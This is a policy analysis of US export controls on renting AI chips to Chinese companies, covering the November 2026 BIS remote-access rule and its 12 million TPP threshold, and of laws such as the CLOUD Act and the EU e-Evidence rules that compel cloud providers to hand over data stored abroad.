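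IAPS argues that the Senate text covers too few services. A Chinese company could avoid it by training on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software, instead of renting bare machines. The House text is too broad, since it could cover ordinary online software and possibly access to AI models. The Commerce Department has already moved to restrict access to models without the Act. In 2026 it told Anthropic that two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, needed a licence for export or transfer to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic shut off access, although IAPS considers it unclear whether existing law lets the department restrict use of a model that stays on an American server.

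Neither version would completely solve the problem of the Texan subsidiary. Engineers in Beijing who logged in to its machines would count as foreign persons. But US export law generally does not treat a US-incorporated company as foreign, so under the House text the subsidiary could probably still use the chips from its own offices.

Tan points out that BIS can restrict renting at foreign data centers by attaching conditions to the licences for their chips, as it does in the January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China. Senator Dave McCormick, the Senate bill's lead sponsor, therefore slightly overstates the gap when he says that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). But licence conditions only work where the chips need a licence, and until November most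 buyers in Malaysia did not need one. BIS then acted without waiting for Congress and controlled supplies to data centers that serve Chinese companies. The Act would still matter for data centers in the United States, because chips sold there are not exports.

The Senate had not voted on the bill by 30 July 2026. Freshfields thought it had a meaningful chance of passing, by itself or as part of the annual defense bill. Any bill that has not passed both chambers will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

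### Control or monitored access

The main objection to controls on renting chips is that they could drive customers to Chinese clouds and chips. Nvidia argues that broad access to American compute keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. A Malaysian operator has to pay for checks on its customers, and might find Huawei's chips less trouble. Tan adds that Southeast Asian countries that gave up American chips might also abandon American technical standards.

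For now, both operators and Chinese developers have few alternatives. Tan reports that Chinese providers are severely short of domestic chips to export, and a Tencent vice president has called the limited supply of chips the company's most severe problem in AI. The Chinese government is also pushing its companies toward domestic chips regardless of what Washington does about renting. As of 2026, the objection is mostly a prediction, though it will become stronger if Huawei can supply large foreign data centers.

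Retaliation is a more immediate danger. When the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and the two governments then suspended both measures for a year. Tan also argues that Washington can use a cloud cutoff only once and might do better to save it until Chinese AI becomes more threatening.

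A better argument for keeping chip rentals legal is that the provider keeps the chips, so it can watch the customer and cut it off. A seller can do neither once its chips are in Shanghai. American intelligence agencies may benefit too, because US surveillance law lets them collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad.

In practice these advantages are limited. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, though Tan thinks they have the technical ability to. King knows of no provider that tells the US government how much compute it rents to Chinese companies. American agencies also have less legal power over a provider such as Datasection than over Amazon or Microsoft.

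Cutting off a customer's cloud access would not undo training that has already finished, because the customer can download the model's weights and run it elsewhere. It would stop the next training run, and it could interrupt a product that still runs on the rented chips. A government worried about one dangerous model therefore has to find out about the training and act before it ends.

The case for monitored access therefore supports compulsory identity checks and reporting rather than leaving the cloud as it was before November 2026. Tan suggests stricter checks on blacklisted companies and their affiliates, audits of customers that rent more than a set amount of compute, and licence reviews only for clusters big enough to train frontier models. These size thresholds would spare small customers and reduce the paperwork that might push operators toward Chinese suppliers. They would also give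 large customers a reason to split their work among providers, so regulators would need to combine the providers' records to see each customer's total.

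## The US rule of November 2026 on data centers that serve companies from China

BIS adopted a size threshold of this kind in its remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule's provisions on rented compute are in a new section of the Export Administration Regulations, 744.24. In outline, anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data center outside the United States now needs a licence if that data center provides a large amount of compute to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo.

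### The conditions for a licence

Section 744.24 is an *end-use control*: the licence requirement depends on how an item will be used, not where it goes. According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers AI chips and computers classified under codes 3A090 and 4A090, except for high-bandwidth memory, plus related software and technology. It also covers equally powerful products that BIS classifies under other codes, such as those for encryption equipment. Export rules normally exempt foreign-made products with a small share of American content, but BIS has removed that exemption here. A server built in Japan around an American AI chip is therefore covered, even if the chip is a minor part of its value.

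The exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. As elsewhere in the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use, so a supplier gains little by not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centers, foundries and chip exporters to check their customers for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau. This check is broader than the prohibition. For example, a supplier needs to do some investigation of a Singaporean start-up with a Chinese minority shareholder, but can rent to it without a licence if neither the start-up nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places.

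The prohibited use is providing "significant" compute, directly or indirectly, to or for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. "Indirectly" covers a reseller that rents chips and passes them on. "For" probably also covers a contractor that trains a model itself and delivers the result to a Chinese client. The data center can be anywhere outside the United States. One in Norway that served Tencent would be covered, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in embargoed countries.

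### The threshold of 12 million TPP

Compute counts as significant above 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit in H200s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

An operator can therefore provide at most 757 H200s without a licence, or about 95 servers with eight chips each. Based on Pilz and Heim's figures for the H100, these servers would use roughly one megawatt. The typical new data center that Pilz and Heim describe has about 20 times that capacity. For the faster B200, the limit is about 333 chips.

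The known rentals are far larger. If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are B200s, they amount to about seven times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s at Datasection, the Japanese provider, amount to 45 times the threshold. Japan is not one of the five countries for which most buyers now need a licence regardless of who their customers are, so section 744.24 is the main new obstacle to the Tencent deal.

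An operator has to add up the compute it provides across *linked data centers*. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites connected so that they can pool their machines, share work and keep copies of the same data, and so function as one. The buildings of one cloud region would presumably count as linked. Most of a global cloud company's network might count too, in which case its Chinese customers everywhere would share one allowance of 757 H200s. A small operator with a single site has the same allowance, so the rule could restrict the largest clouds more than their small competitors.

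It is less clear whether customers share the allowance. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) refers to compute provided to "an entity" from a D:5 country, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H200s each would each fall below the threshold but together exceed it. A cautious operator would count them together, since the rule is meant to limit what a data center supplies to such companies.

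### What 758 chips could train

BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from training or running advanced models that could help with weapons design, cyber-espionage or disinformation. A rough calculation helps in judging whether 12 million TPP is a sensible place to start. Suppose a developer uses 758 H200s for 90 days without interruption. In 16-bit arithmetic, each chip can do at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, so the total is:

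758 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could come close to doubling this.

Frontier models take much more computation to train. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. The 758 chips would need more than two years to train GPT-4 and over 50 years to train Grok 4. Developers seldom publish figures for their newest models, but the size of their data centers suggests an upper limit. The Abilene site in Texas, with compute equal to about a million H100s, could do roughly 3 × 10^27 operations in the same 90 days, about 1,300 times as many as the 758-chip cluster at the threshold.

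A company that stays under the threshold could train a less ambitious model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate as fast as H200s. The same training would take about five months on 758 chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, nearly three times the threshold, so it would now need a licence to rent the same cluster abroad.

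The threshold is therefore very low if the only concern is frontier training. It makes more sense as a limit on running models, because a few hundred chips can serve a large number of users or operate many AI agents at once. A low limit also allows for long contracts. TPP measures speed, so the limit is the same for an afternoon as for five years, and 757 H200s working for five years could do about 4.7 × 10^25 operations, more than was needed to train GPT-4. However, such a low limit also covers commercial work with no obvious military value, such as a Chinese carmaker's customer service.

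### Chips already in the data center

BIS has attached the control to the chip. A supplier's shipment of new chips is an ordinary export or re-export, and BIS now asks whom the data center will serve before allowing it. BIS has not declared that renting out a chip is an export. In 2009 and 2014, it took the position that providing computing capacity is a service outside the regulations. According to Wiley, the rule narrows that position considerably but does not entirely overturn it.

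The rule also applies after chips have been exported. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control in-country transfers, and defines these to include a change in an item's end use within the same foreign country. If a data center begins to provide significant compute to Chinese companies after the chips are installed, BIS treats the change as a transfer, even if no chip moves or changes hands. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

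Suppose the hypothetical data center in Malaysia already holds 5,000 H200s:

| Event | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| The German manufacturer rents 2,000 H200s | No |
| The Chinese developer rents 500 (7.9 million TPP) | No |
| The developer expands to 1,000 (15.8 million TPP) | Yes |
| A Malaysian reseller rents 1,000 and passes them on to the developer | Yes |
| A Chinese online shop rents 1,000 to recommend products | No |
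| With the developer at 1,000, the operator orders 200 more chips for the German manufacturer | Probably |

BIS requires a licence for chips destined for a data center that provides significant compute to Chinese companies, and the requirement does not appear to be limited to the chips those companies will use. One large Chinese tenant could therefore hold up deliveries meant for the data center's other customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the compute that serves customers from D:5 countries and Macau separate from the rest.

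The operator's American parent exempts the data center from the separate licence for chips going to Malaysia, but section 744.24 has no such exemption. In this section, BIS claims broader authority based on technology than in any earlier chip rule. The European Community objected in 1982 to American control over where goods went after they had left the United States. BIS now also claims authority over who can use a foreign machine years after its sale.

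### Exceptions, reviews and existing services

The online shop in the table needs no licence because BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception lets Chinese companies do a good deal of everyday business in Southeast Asia without a licence, but it is hard to enforce. ByteDance recommends videos on TikTok and also develops large language models, and it can use the same H200s for both. An operator that relies on the exception has to know what its customer is running, and a customer could describe its work as recommendation and switch to training later.

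For uses that need a licence, BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial for sales to companies with a Chinese parent (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese developer that wants to own 1,000 H200s in Malaysia is therefore less likely to get a licence than a Malaysian operator that wants to rent them to the same developer. The difference is reasonable because the operator keeps the chips and can cut the developer off. BIS could also use licence conditions to require identity checks and usage records, which none of its general rules require.

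Some supporters describe the rule as stricter than it is. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it by saying, "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." But BIS could still let Chinese companies rent large numbers of these chips under case-by-case review.

Data centers that were providing significant compute to such companies before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This penalty is indirect, probably because of a gap in the rule's legal basis. When a Chinese customer keeps using chips it rented last year, the end use has not changed, so it is hard to identify a transfer that needs a licence. BIS can still block the operator from getting more chips. That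 threat may be as effective as a fine for a provider that plans to expand, but a provider with a finished data center and a five-year contract might keep serving its customer without a licence.

### The Treasury and the National Security Council

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, ordered and wrote the rule. This is unusual, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

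The timing suggests a political reason. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under investigation. But the scandal cannot explain the whole rule. Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster writes that the industry had expected some of its provisions.

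Who wrote the rule probably does not affect its validity, because BIS issued it under its own powers. It may affect how the rule works, since BIS officials now have to interpret a text that others drafted and issue licenses under it. The outside drafting is also some evidence that the White House considers rented compute too important to security to leave to the Commerce Department, which promotes American trade.

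### Authority without a new law

Congress was already considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, and the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate had argued that BIS lacked that power. An operator challenging the rule could cite both and argue that Congress would hardly have needed the bill if BIS could already control renting.

This argument is weak for new shipments, because BIS has long refused exports based on what a buyer would do with the goods, and whom a data center will serve is a similar question. The argument is stronger for chips already installed. An operator could say that it bought the chips to rent them out and still does, so their end use is the same whoever the tenant is. BIS would reply that training a Chinese company's model is a different use from analyzing a German manufacturer's data. Its reading seems defensible, because people usually describe a computer's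 use by the work it does. But American courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes in 2024, and a judge could find that BIS had stretched the word "transfer" too far.

The courts may not consider the question soon. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge federal rules. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 Act to impose the changes without first asking for comments. An operator might have to break the rule and then contest the penalty, which few will want to do while they depend on BIS for their next chips.

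BIS's arguments about past deployments are weaker. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because companies with Chinese parents already needed licences to obtain the chips themselves. Morrison Foerster considers several of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments open to challenge, and operators had relied for years on BIS's own advisory opinions. If BIS now pursued operators for ordinary commercial rentals, they would have a good defense that it had never warned them. The 90-day provision, which lets these rentals continue while operators apply, also suggests that BIS does not think all of them were illegal.

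The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can still revise it. Morrison Foerster highlights the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers as issues for companies to raise. BIS keeps individual licence decisions confidential, so outsiders will probably learn how it uses its discretion only when companies disclose the results, as Microsoft did with its licences for the Emirates.

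### Splitting the work and hiding the owner

Companies can get around a size threshold by staying below it in many places. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,000 chips without anyone needing a licence. Training one large model this way is difficult, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between sites are much slower than those inside a building. Researchers have found methods that need less communication, but these make training more complicated. Answering users' questions is easy to split, since each request is independent. Producing practice data for a model, a growing part of AI development, is also easy to split.

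Splitting is also hard at the scale on which Chinese companies now rent, which King's lower estimate put at 670,000 H100-equivalents. At 757 chips per site, that would take about 885 unconnected data centers. Malaysia has 55 data centers in operation, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, a Business Times report (Tan, 2026). Splitting could keep smaller developers supplied, but it could not replace clusters like Tencent's.

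Hiding the customer's identity is a more serious problem, because one successful disguise can give access to a whole cluster. The test depends on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, and companies can change both on paper. A Chinese founder might set up a parent company in Singapore, or a front company might sign the contract and let someone else log in. BIS requires checks on ownership and control to catch such arrangements, but the operator has to rely largely on documents the customer supplies.

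Several companies may stand between a chip and its user. According to a *New York Times* report cited by the Business Times, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by YTL, a Malaysian company. A supplier that checked only the buyer would have found a Singaporean parent. Section 744.24 would also require the supplier to ask whom Speedmatrix served, which would make Alibaba's headquarters in China relevant.

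Even then, BIS would need a way to check the answer. It began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and did not blacklist the company until November 2026. To enforce section 744.24, inspectors would need contracts, payment records and logs of who used the machines, as well as a count of the chips. BIS can demand these from an American parent, but with a Malaysian or Japanese operator it has to rely on licence conditions, informants or the host government.

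### Pressure on host governments

BIS threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and other trade penalties, which puts pressure on governments as well as companies. It could also add foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily ban them from receiving exports.

In the pipeline dispute of 1982, Washington punished the companies that defied it. The new threat also covers countries whose own companies may have done nothing wrong, and its terms are vague. For example, a government that keeps no records of who rents compute might be tolerating evasion, or it might have no law requiring them. Import restrictions would probably need a separate legal basis, since the Export Control Reform Act deals with goods leaving the United States. They would still worry a country like Malaysia, which sells a lot of electronics to American customers.

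On 12 November, before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said the government was considering a law to let it monitor data centers' operations, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law would give Malaysia the information it now lacks. Malaysia would also be doing much of BIS's work, using its undisputed authority over its own territory.

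The same thing happened on a smaller scale on 24 November, after the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were involved in diverting advanced computing hardware. Malaysia's investment authority prepared to advise every data center operator in the country not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This advice goes further than the Entity List, which restricts the supply of goods, software and technology but not the leasing of floor space, so BIS had to rely on Malaysian landlords to evict Speedmatrix from a Malaysian building. Malaysia's trade ministry disputed BIS's listing of PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, saying that it was not a Malaysian entity. Tan identifies it as an Indonesian subsidiary.

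The effect on investment is uncertain. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects with many Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data center project predicted that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity "may not happen". This is one anonymous person's guess, and some of that capacity may never have been firm. The same source said that operators had contracted for more electricity than they needed, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients, because locking in the price could be worth more than the penalty for not using the power.

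Complying with the US rule protects Malaysia's largest source of foreign investment and its supply of chips, at some risk to investment from China and Singapore. Mustaffa reports that American companies accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of the country's approved foreign investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that China and Singapore accounted for about 38 billion each.

### China's response

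China objected within a day of the rule's release. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. The Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. The ministry did not specify any countermeasures, and it also asked for a return to consultation. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, notes that the warning came days before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Both ministries may have been speaking partly with the summit in mind.

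The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction resembles the European one of 1982. It has some merit, since a Malaysian company may now need American permission to serve a Chinese customer in Malaysia. But China has claimed similar jurisdiction. Its rare earth controls of October 2025, which it soon suspended, covered some foreign-made products that contained Chinese materials.

China could also put pressure on the operators. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows Chinese companies to sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. A Malaysian operator that ended a contract to comply with section 744.24 might have to defend itself in a Chinese court. It could probably ignore a judgment against it if it had no business or assets in China, but many operators that rent to Chinese companies hope to keep them as customers.

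## How courts and police compel cloud companies to hand over data stored abroad

Governments also give operators conflicting orders about the data on their machines. Police investigating a crime often want emails, files or account records stored in another country. Traditionally they use a *mutual legal assistance treaty* (MLAT), under which one government asks another to obtain the evidence. The second government reviews the request under its own law, gets a court order if necessary and passes the data on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) reports that this can take many months. *Compelled access* is a legal power to make a company hand over data whether or not its customer agrees. It is usually much faster, because a cloud company can often retrieve a file from another continent in minutes.

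### The Microsoft Ireland case

In December 2013, a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for an MSN email account that investigators connected to drug trafficking. Agents served it at Microsoft's headquarters in Washington State. Microsoft handed over the records it kept in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails, which were stored in a Dublin data center run by a wholly owned subsidiary.

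Microsoft acknowledged that staff in some of its US offices had a program that could collect data from any of its servers worldwide, so it could have retrieved the data without sending anyone to Dublin. The dispute was therefore about whether the data's location mattered legally, even though it made little difference to how Microsoft could retrieve it.

The government compared the warrant to a subpoena, which American courts had long used to make companies produce their own records from abroad. Microsoft replied that Congress had chosen the word "warrant", and that American warrants traditionally apply only within the United States. It added that the emails belonged to a customer and were not its own business records. A district judge sided with the government.

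In *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), three Second Circuit judges unanimously reversed that decision. American courts presume that a statute applies only at home unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the judges found no such indication in the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the law behind the warrant. They decided that the statute was mainly about users' privacy, which would be invaded where Microsoft got hold of the emails, in Dublin, so enforcing the warrant would mean applying the statute abroad. If they had decided that the statute was mainly about disclosing data to the government, the warrant would have been valid, because the disclosure would happen in the United States.

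Microsoft stored an account near the country that the user entered when signing up, and it did not check the answer. The court did not know this customer's nationality or location, and under its reasoning neither mattered, so an American drug dealer in New York could put emails beyond the reach of an American warrant by claiming to live in Ireland. JD Supra notes that the concurring opinion raised this risk.

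The full Second Circuit refused to rehear the case in January 2017, with four judges dissenting (*Microsoft Corp. v. United States*, 2017). Many judges elsewhere declined to follow the ruling. It was especially hard to apply to Google, which split files into pieces and moved them between data centers automatically, so it could not always tell which country an email was in.

The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018, but Congress settled the question in March, before the Court ruled, by passing the CLOUD Act. The act requires providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is stored inside or outside the United States. Prosecutors then got a new warrant, and the Court declared the dispute moot in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018) without deciding which side had been right.

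The Justice Department says the Act gave investigators no new authority and only restored the usual understanding of the law. That is fair for most of the country, but in New York the law had been different for almost two years.

### Which companies must comply

The Act covers companies that offer the public either communications services, such as email, or "computer storage or processing services". The second category includes cloud storage and rented GPUs. The Act probably does not cover a colocation landlord that sells only floor space, power and cooling, though prosecutors could try an ordinary subpoena or ask local police to search the building.

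American courts must also have jurisdiction over the company, and the CLOUD Act did not change the test for this. A company based in the United States easily meets it. For a foreign company, judges consider how far it has deliberately sought business in the United States, so a company headquartered in Europe can still be subject to American jurisdiction. OVHcloud, the largest French cloud company, has data centers in the United States and has publicly acknowledged that it complies with the Act, as Propp reports in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

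Congress did not define "possession, custody, or control", but the phrase is familiar from the rules on evidence in lawsuits. Some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data. Others, including those in New York, ask whether the company can obtain the data in practice. A parent company usually passes both tests for data held by a wholly owned subsidiary, since it can replace directors who refuse to cooperate. A subsidiary seldom has a legal right to its parent's files, although it may have access to them in practice.

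### The warrant and the grounds for challenging it

Prosecutors normally need a warrant for the contents of files. A judge must find probable cause, from a sworn statement, that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. The warrant must also describe the data in detail. The Justice Department calls these requirements "perhaps the toughest in the world". The statute itself lets the government obtain some stored content by subpoena if it notifies the customer. But prosecutors have generally used warrants since an appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires them for email.

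Other records are easier to get. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, payment details and connection times. To get fuller usage logs, prosecutors have to show a judge specific facts suggesting that the logs are relevant to a criminal investigation. Deliberate violations of export controls are crimes, so prosecutors could request these logs to find out how many GPUs a Chinese tenant of an American operator had used and when.

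If foreign law forbids disclosure, the provider can ask the court to modify or cancel the demand. The U.S. Congress' *CLOUD Act* (2018) created a special procedure for this and gave providers 14 days to use it. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a "United States person" nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires such a government to have a CLOUD Act agreement in force with the United States.

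The judge then weighs both countries' interests, the penalties the provider might face, the customer's and provider's ties to each country, the importance of the evidence, and whether investigators could get it in a less harmful way. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2703*, the provider must preserve the data in the meantime but does not have to hand it over unless the court finds it is needed immediately.

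The procedure is therefore available only for the countries where it is least needed, because the agreements already remove most conflicts. For any other country, the provider has to rely on older case law, under which judges weigh similar interests but have often ordered companies to break foreign law. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), a lawsuit over a plane crash, the Supreme Court held that a French ban on giving evidence to foreigners did not deprive American courts of the power to demand it. In 2019, an appeals court in Washington upheld penalties of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that had refused to produce records from China.

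### Agreements that let foreign police ask directly

The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids American providers to give the contents of communications to foreign governments, so British police investigating a murder in London used to need American help to read the suspect's Gmail account. A CLOUD Act agreement removes such restrictions in both countries and lets each country's police send orders directly to the other's companies.

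The orders must concern serious crime, target specific people or accounts, and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. Foreign police may not use them to target Americans or people in the United States. A company's obligation to comply has to come from the law of the country making the demand, not from the agreement itself.

Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The Justice Department told Congress in late 2024 that British authorities had made more than 20,000 requests in about two years, mostly for live interception rather than stored files, while American authorities had sent 63 to British companies. The department had predicted in 2019 that foreign police would benefit more because American companies hold so much of the world's data. The EU began talks on an agreement in 2019, but Propp reports that they have stalled under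 the second Trump administration.

### The German manufacturer's files

Suppose American prosecutors suspect the German manufacturer of paying bribes through a bank in New York and want the contracts it keeps in the Malaysian data center. They can serve a warrant on the operator's American parent, which offers storage to the public and is plainly under US jurisdiction. If the parent's administrators can open the files from headquarters, the parent has control of them under either test. If only the staff in Malaysia can open them, the parent probably still has to order its subsidiary to retrieve them.

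The parent cannot use the manufacturer's nationality or the location of the files as a defense. Neither Germany nor Malaysia has a CLOUD Act agreement, so the special procedure is unavailable and the parent would have to argue from the older case law. Prosecutors can ask for an order that bars the provider from telling the manufacturer about the warrant, so the manufacturer might not learn of it for months.

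If a Malaysian company with no American business bought the operator, prosecutors would have to use the legal assistance treaty between the United States and Malaysia or approach the manufacturer itself. Encryption can also protect the files if only the manufacturer has the key.

These powers are narrower than the political debate sometimes suggests, since they cover evidence of particular crimes and do not let prosecutors browse a foreign company's trade secrets. Intelligence agencies work under other laws, such as Section 702, that do not require a warrant for each foreign target. Even so, the Dutch government treated American ownership of the company that operates the Netherlands' national ID system as a matter of national security, and Propp reports that it cited the CLOUD Act, a law enforcement statute, when it blocked an American purchase of the company.

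### European orders since August 2026

Many countries have similar powers. The Justice Department lists France, Ireland, Brazil, Australia and the United Kingdom among those that claim authority to compel others to produce data stored abroad. More than 60 countries had joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime by 2019. It requires each member to have the power to order anyone in its territory to hand over data they possess or control, and it makes no exception for data stored abroad.

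The EU's e-Evidence rules, which took effect on 18 August 2026, go further in some respects. Before then, a French prosecutor who wanted data from a provider in Ireland normally had to go through the Irish authorities. Now they can send a binding order straight to the provider's establishment or legal representative there. According to Judge-Raza (2026) in *EU e-Evidence*, the rules apply wherever the data is stored, even to companies with no office or servers in the EU. Such a company is covered if it has a significant number of users in the EU or targets its services at EU countries, but not merely because Europeans can open its website.

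Providers generally have 10 days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency that threatens someone's life or critical infrastructure. Member states must set a maximum fine of at least 2% of worldwide turnover. Prosecutors can order disclosure of basic subscriber data on their own, but a judge has to approve orders for content.

A provider can object that the order would make it break the law of a country outside the EU, but not simply that the data is stored there. If the investigators persist, a court in their own country weighs the competing interests and may uphold the order despite the conflict. This is close to the American procedure, except that a provider can use it even if the foreign country has no agreement with the EU. Judge-Raza warns US providers that disclosing communications content under a European order may violate the Stored Communications Act. An EU-US agreement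 could remove that conflict.

Several countries' investigators could therefore try to get the German manufacturer's files:

| Investigators | Whom they would probably order | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| American | The operator's US parent | Encryption, or a judge who defers to foreign law |
| Malaysian | The operator | The operator may lack the keys or administrator access |
| German | The manufacturer | The company might destroy or hide evidence |
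| French | The cloud company's representative in the EU | US law on disclosing content |
| British | The US parent, under the CLOUD Act agreement | The suspected crime must be serious |

### The Canadian order to OVHcloud

OVHcloud has advertised its services as a refuge from such foreign demands. In April 2024, Canadian police obtained an order requiring the French parent company and its Canadian subsidiary to produce subscriber and account data for four internet addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a critique by a Canadian lawyer who handles such demands, notes that the police did not seek the content of any communications.

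OVHcloud replied that the subsidiary did not control the data and that French law barred the parent company from releasing it. heise online's *Canadian Court* reports that the French economy ministry confirmed in two letters that direct disclosure would be illegal. OVHcloud had already preserved the data, and the justice ministry offered to speed up a request made through official channels.

On 25 September 2025, Judge Heather Perkins-McVey of the Ontario Court of Justice upheld the order against both companies. She found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, partly because its website presents OVHcloud as one global business with data centers there. She also found that the subsidiary had enough possession or control of the data, since it had once given police information about an address in Germany. In her view, police could choose between the treaty and a direct order.

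The companies asked a higher court to review the decision and did not hand over the data. OVHcloud (2026) announced on 31 July that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and obstructing justice. OVHcloud said it would contest the charges, and there was no verdict as of early December 2026.

The finding about the subsidiary looks weak. As privacylawyer.ca argues, if a subsidiary once passed on data with its parent's help, that shows the parent cooperated, not that the subsidiary can demand the data. The ruling also gives foreign companies a reason to be less helpful to Canadian police, because past cooperation can count against them. An earlier Quebec case required TD Bank to produce records held by a foreign subsidiary, but TD Bank was the parent and had control.

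Jurisdiction over the French parent is less clear. The "virtual presence" test comes from a 2018 British Columbia case about Craigslist, a classified ads site that had already promised to obey a Canadian order, whereas OVHcloud had refused from the start. Still, a company that earns money in a country can hardly expect complete immunity from its courts. The Budapest Convention lets a state order a provider that offers services on its territory to produce subscriber information, but only information about those services. If the four customers had no connection to Canada, the convention would be a poor basis for demanding their data.

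Canada's Parliament has since considered Bill C-22, which would let courts authorize police to request subscriber and transmission data directly from foreign platforms, according to Geist (2026). The bill somewhat supports the argument that existing law did not clearly allow orders to companies abroad. But Parliament may also have wanted to confirm a power courts had already recognized.

### Blocking laws

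The French law that OVHcloud relied on is a *blocking law*, which forbids people and companies from giving information to foreign authorities except through official channels. France passed it in 1968 and strengthened it in 2022. According to heise online, violators can face six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000. In the only well-known conviction, France's highest court in 2007 upheld a €10,000 fine against a lawyer who had sought information for an American lawsuit.

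Perkins-McVey gave the French law little weight because she saw no real risk of prosecution. The lawyer at privacylawyer.ca objects that a law is binding even if prosecutors rarely use it. Courts have a reason to consider enforcement, since a state could otherwise shield its companies from every foreign investigation by passing a law it never meant to enforce. But considering enforcement also encourages France to prosecute a company for obeying a foreign court, to show that it will enforce the law. France's offer to process a request within weeks is a better argument for OVHcloud, because Canada could have obtained the evidence without making anyone break the law.

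The EU's main provision, Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows recognition or enforcement of a foreign order to disclose personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. But the article leaves room for other legal grounds for transferring data. The European Commission told the US Supreme Court in the Microsoft case that a treaty request was the preferred route but that exceptions might apply. European data protection regulators took a stricter view in 2019, finding little legal basis for answering a CLOUD Act warrant outside an agreement, except in cases such as a threat to someone's life. Unlawful transfers can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

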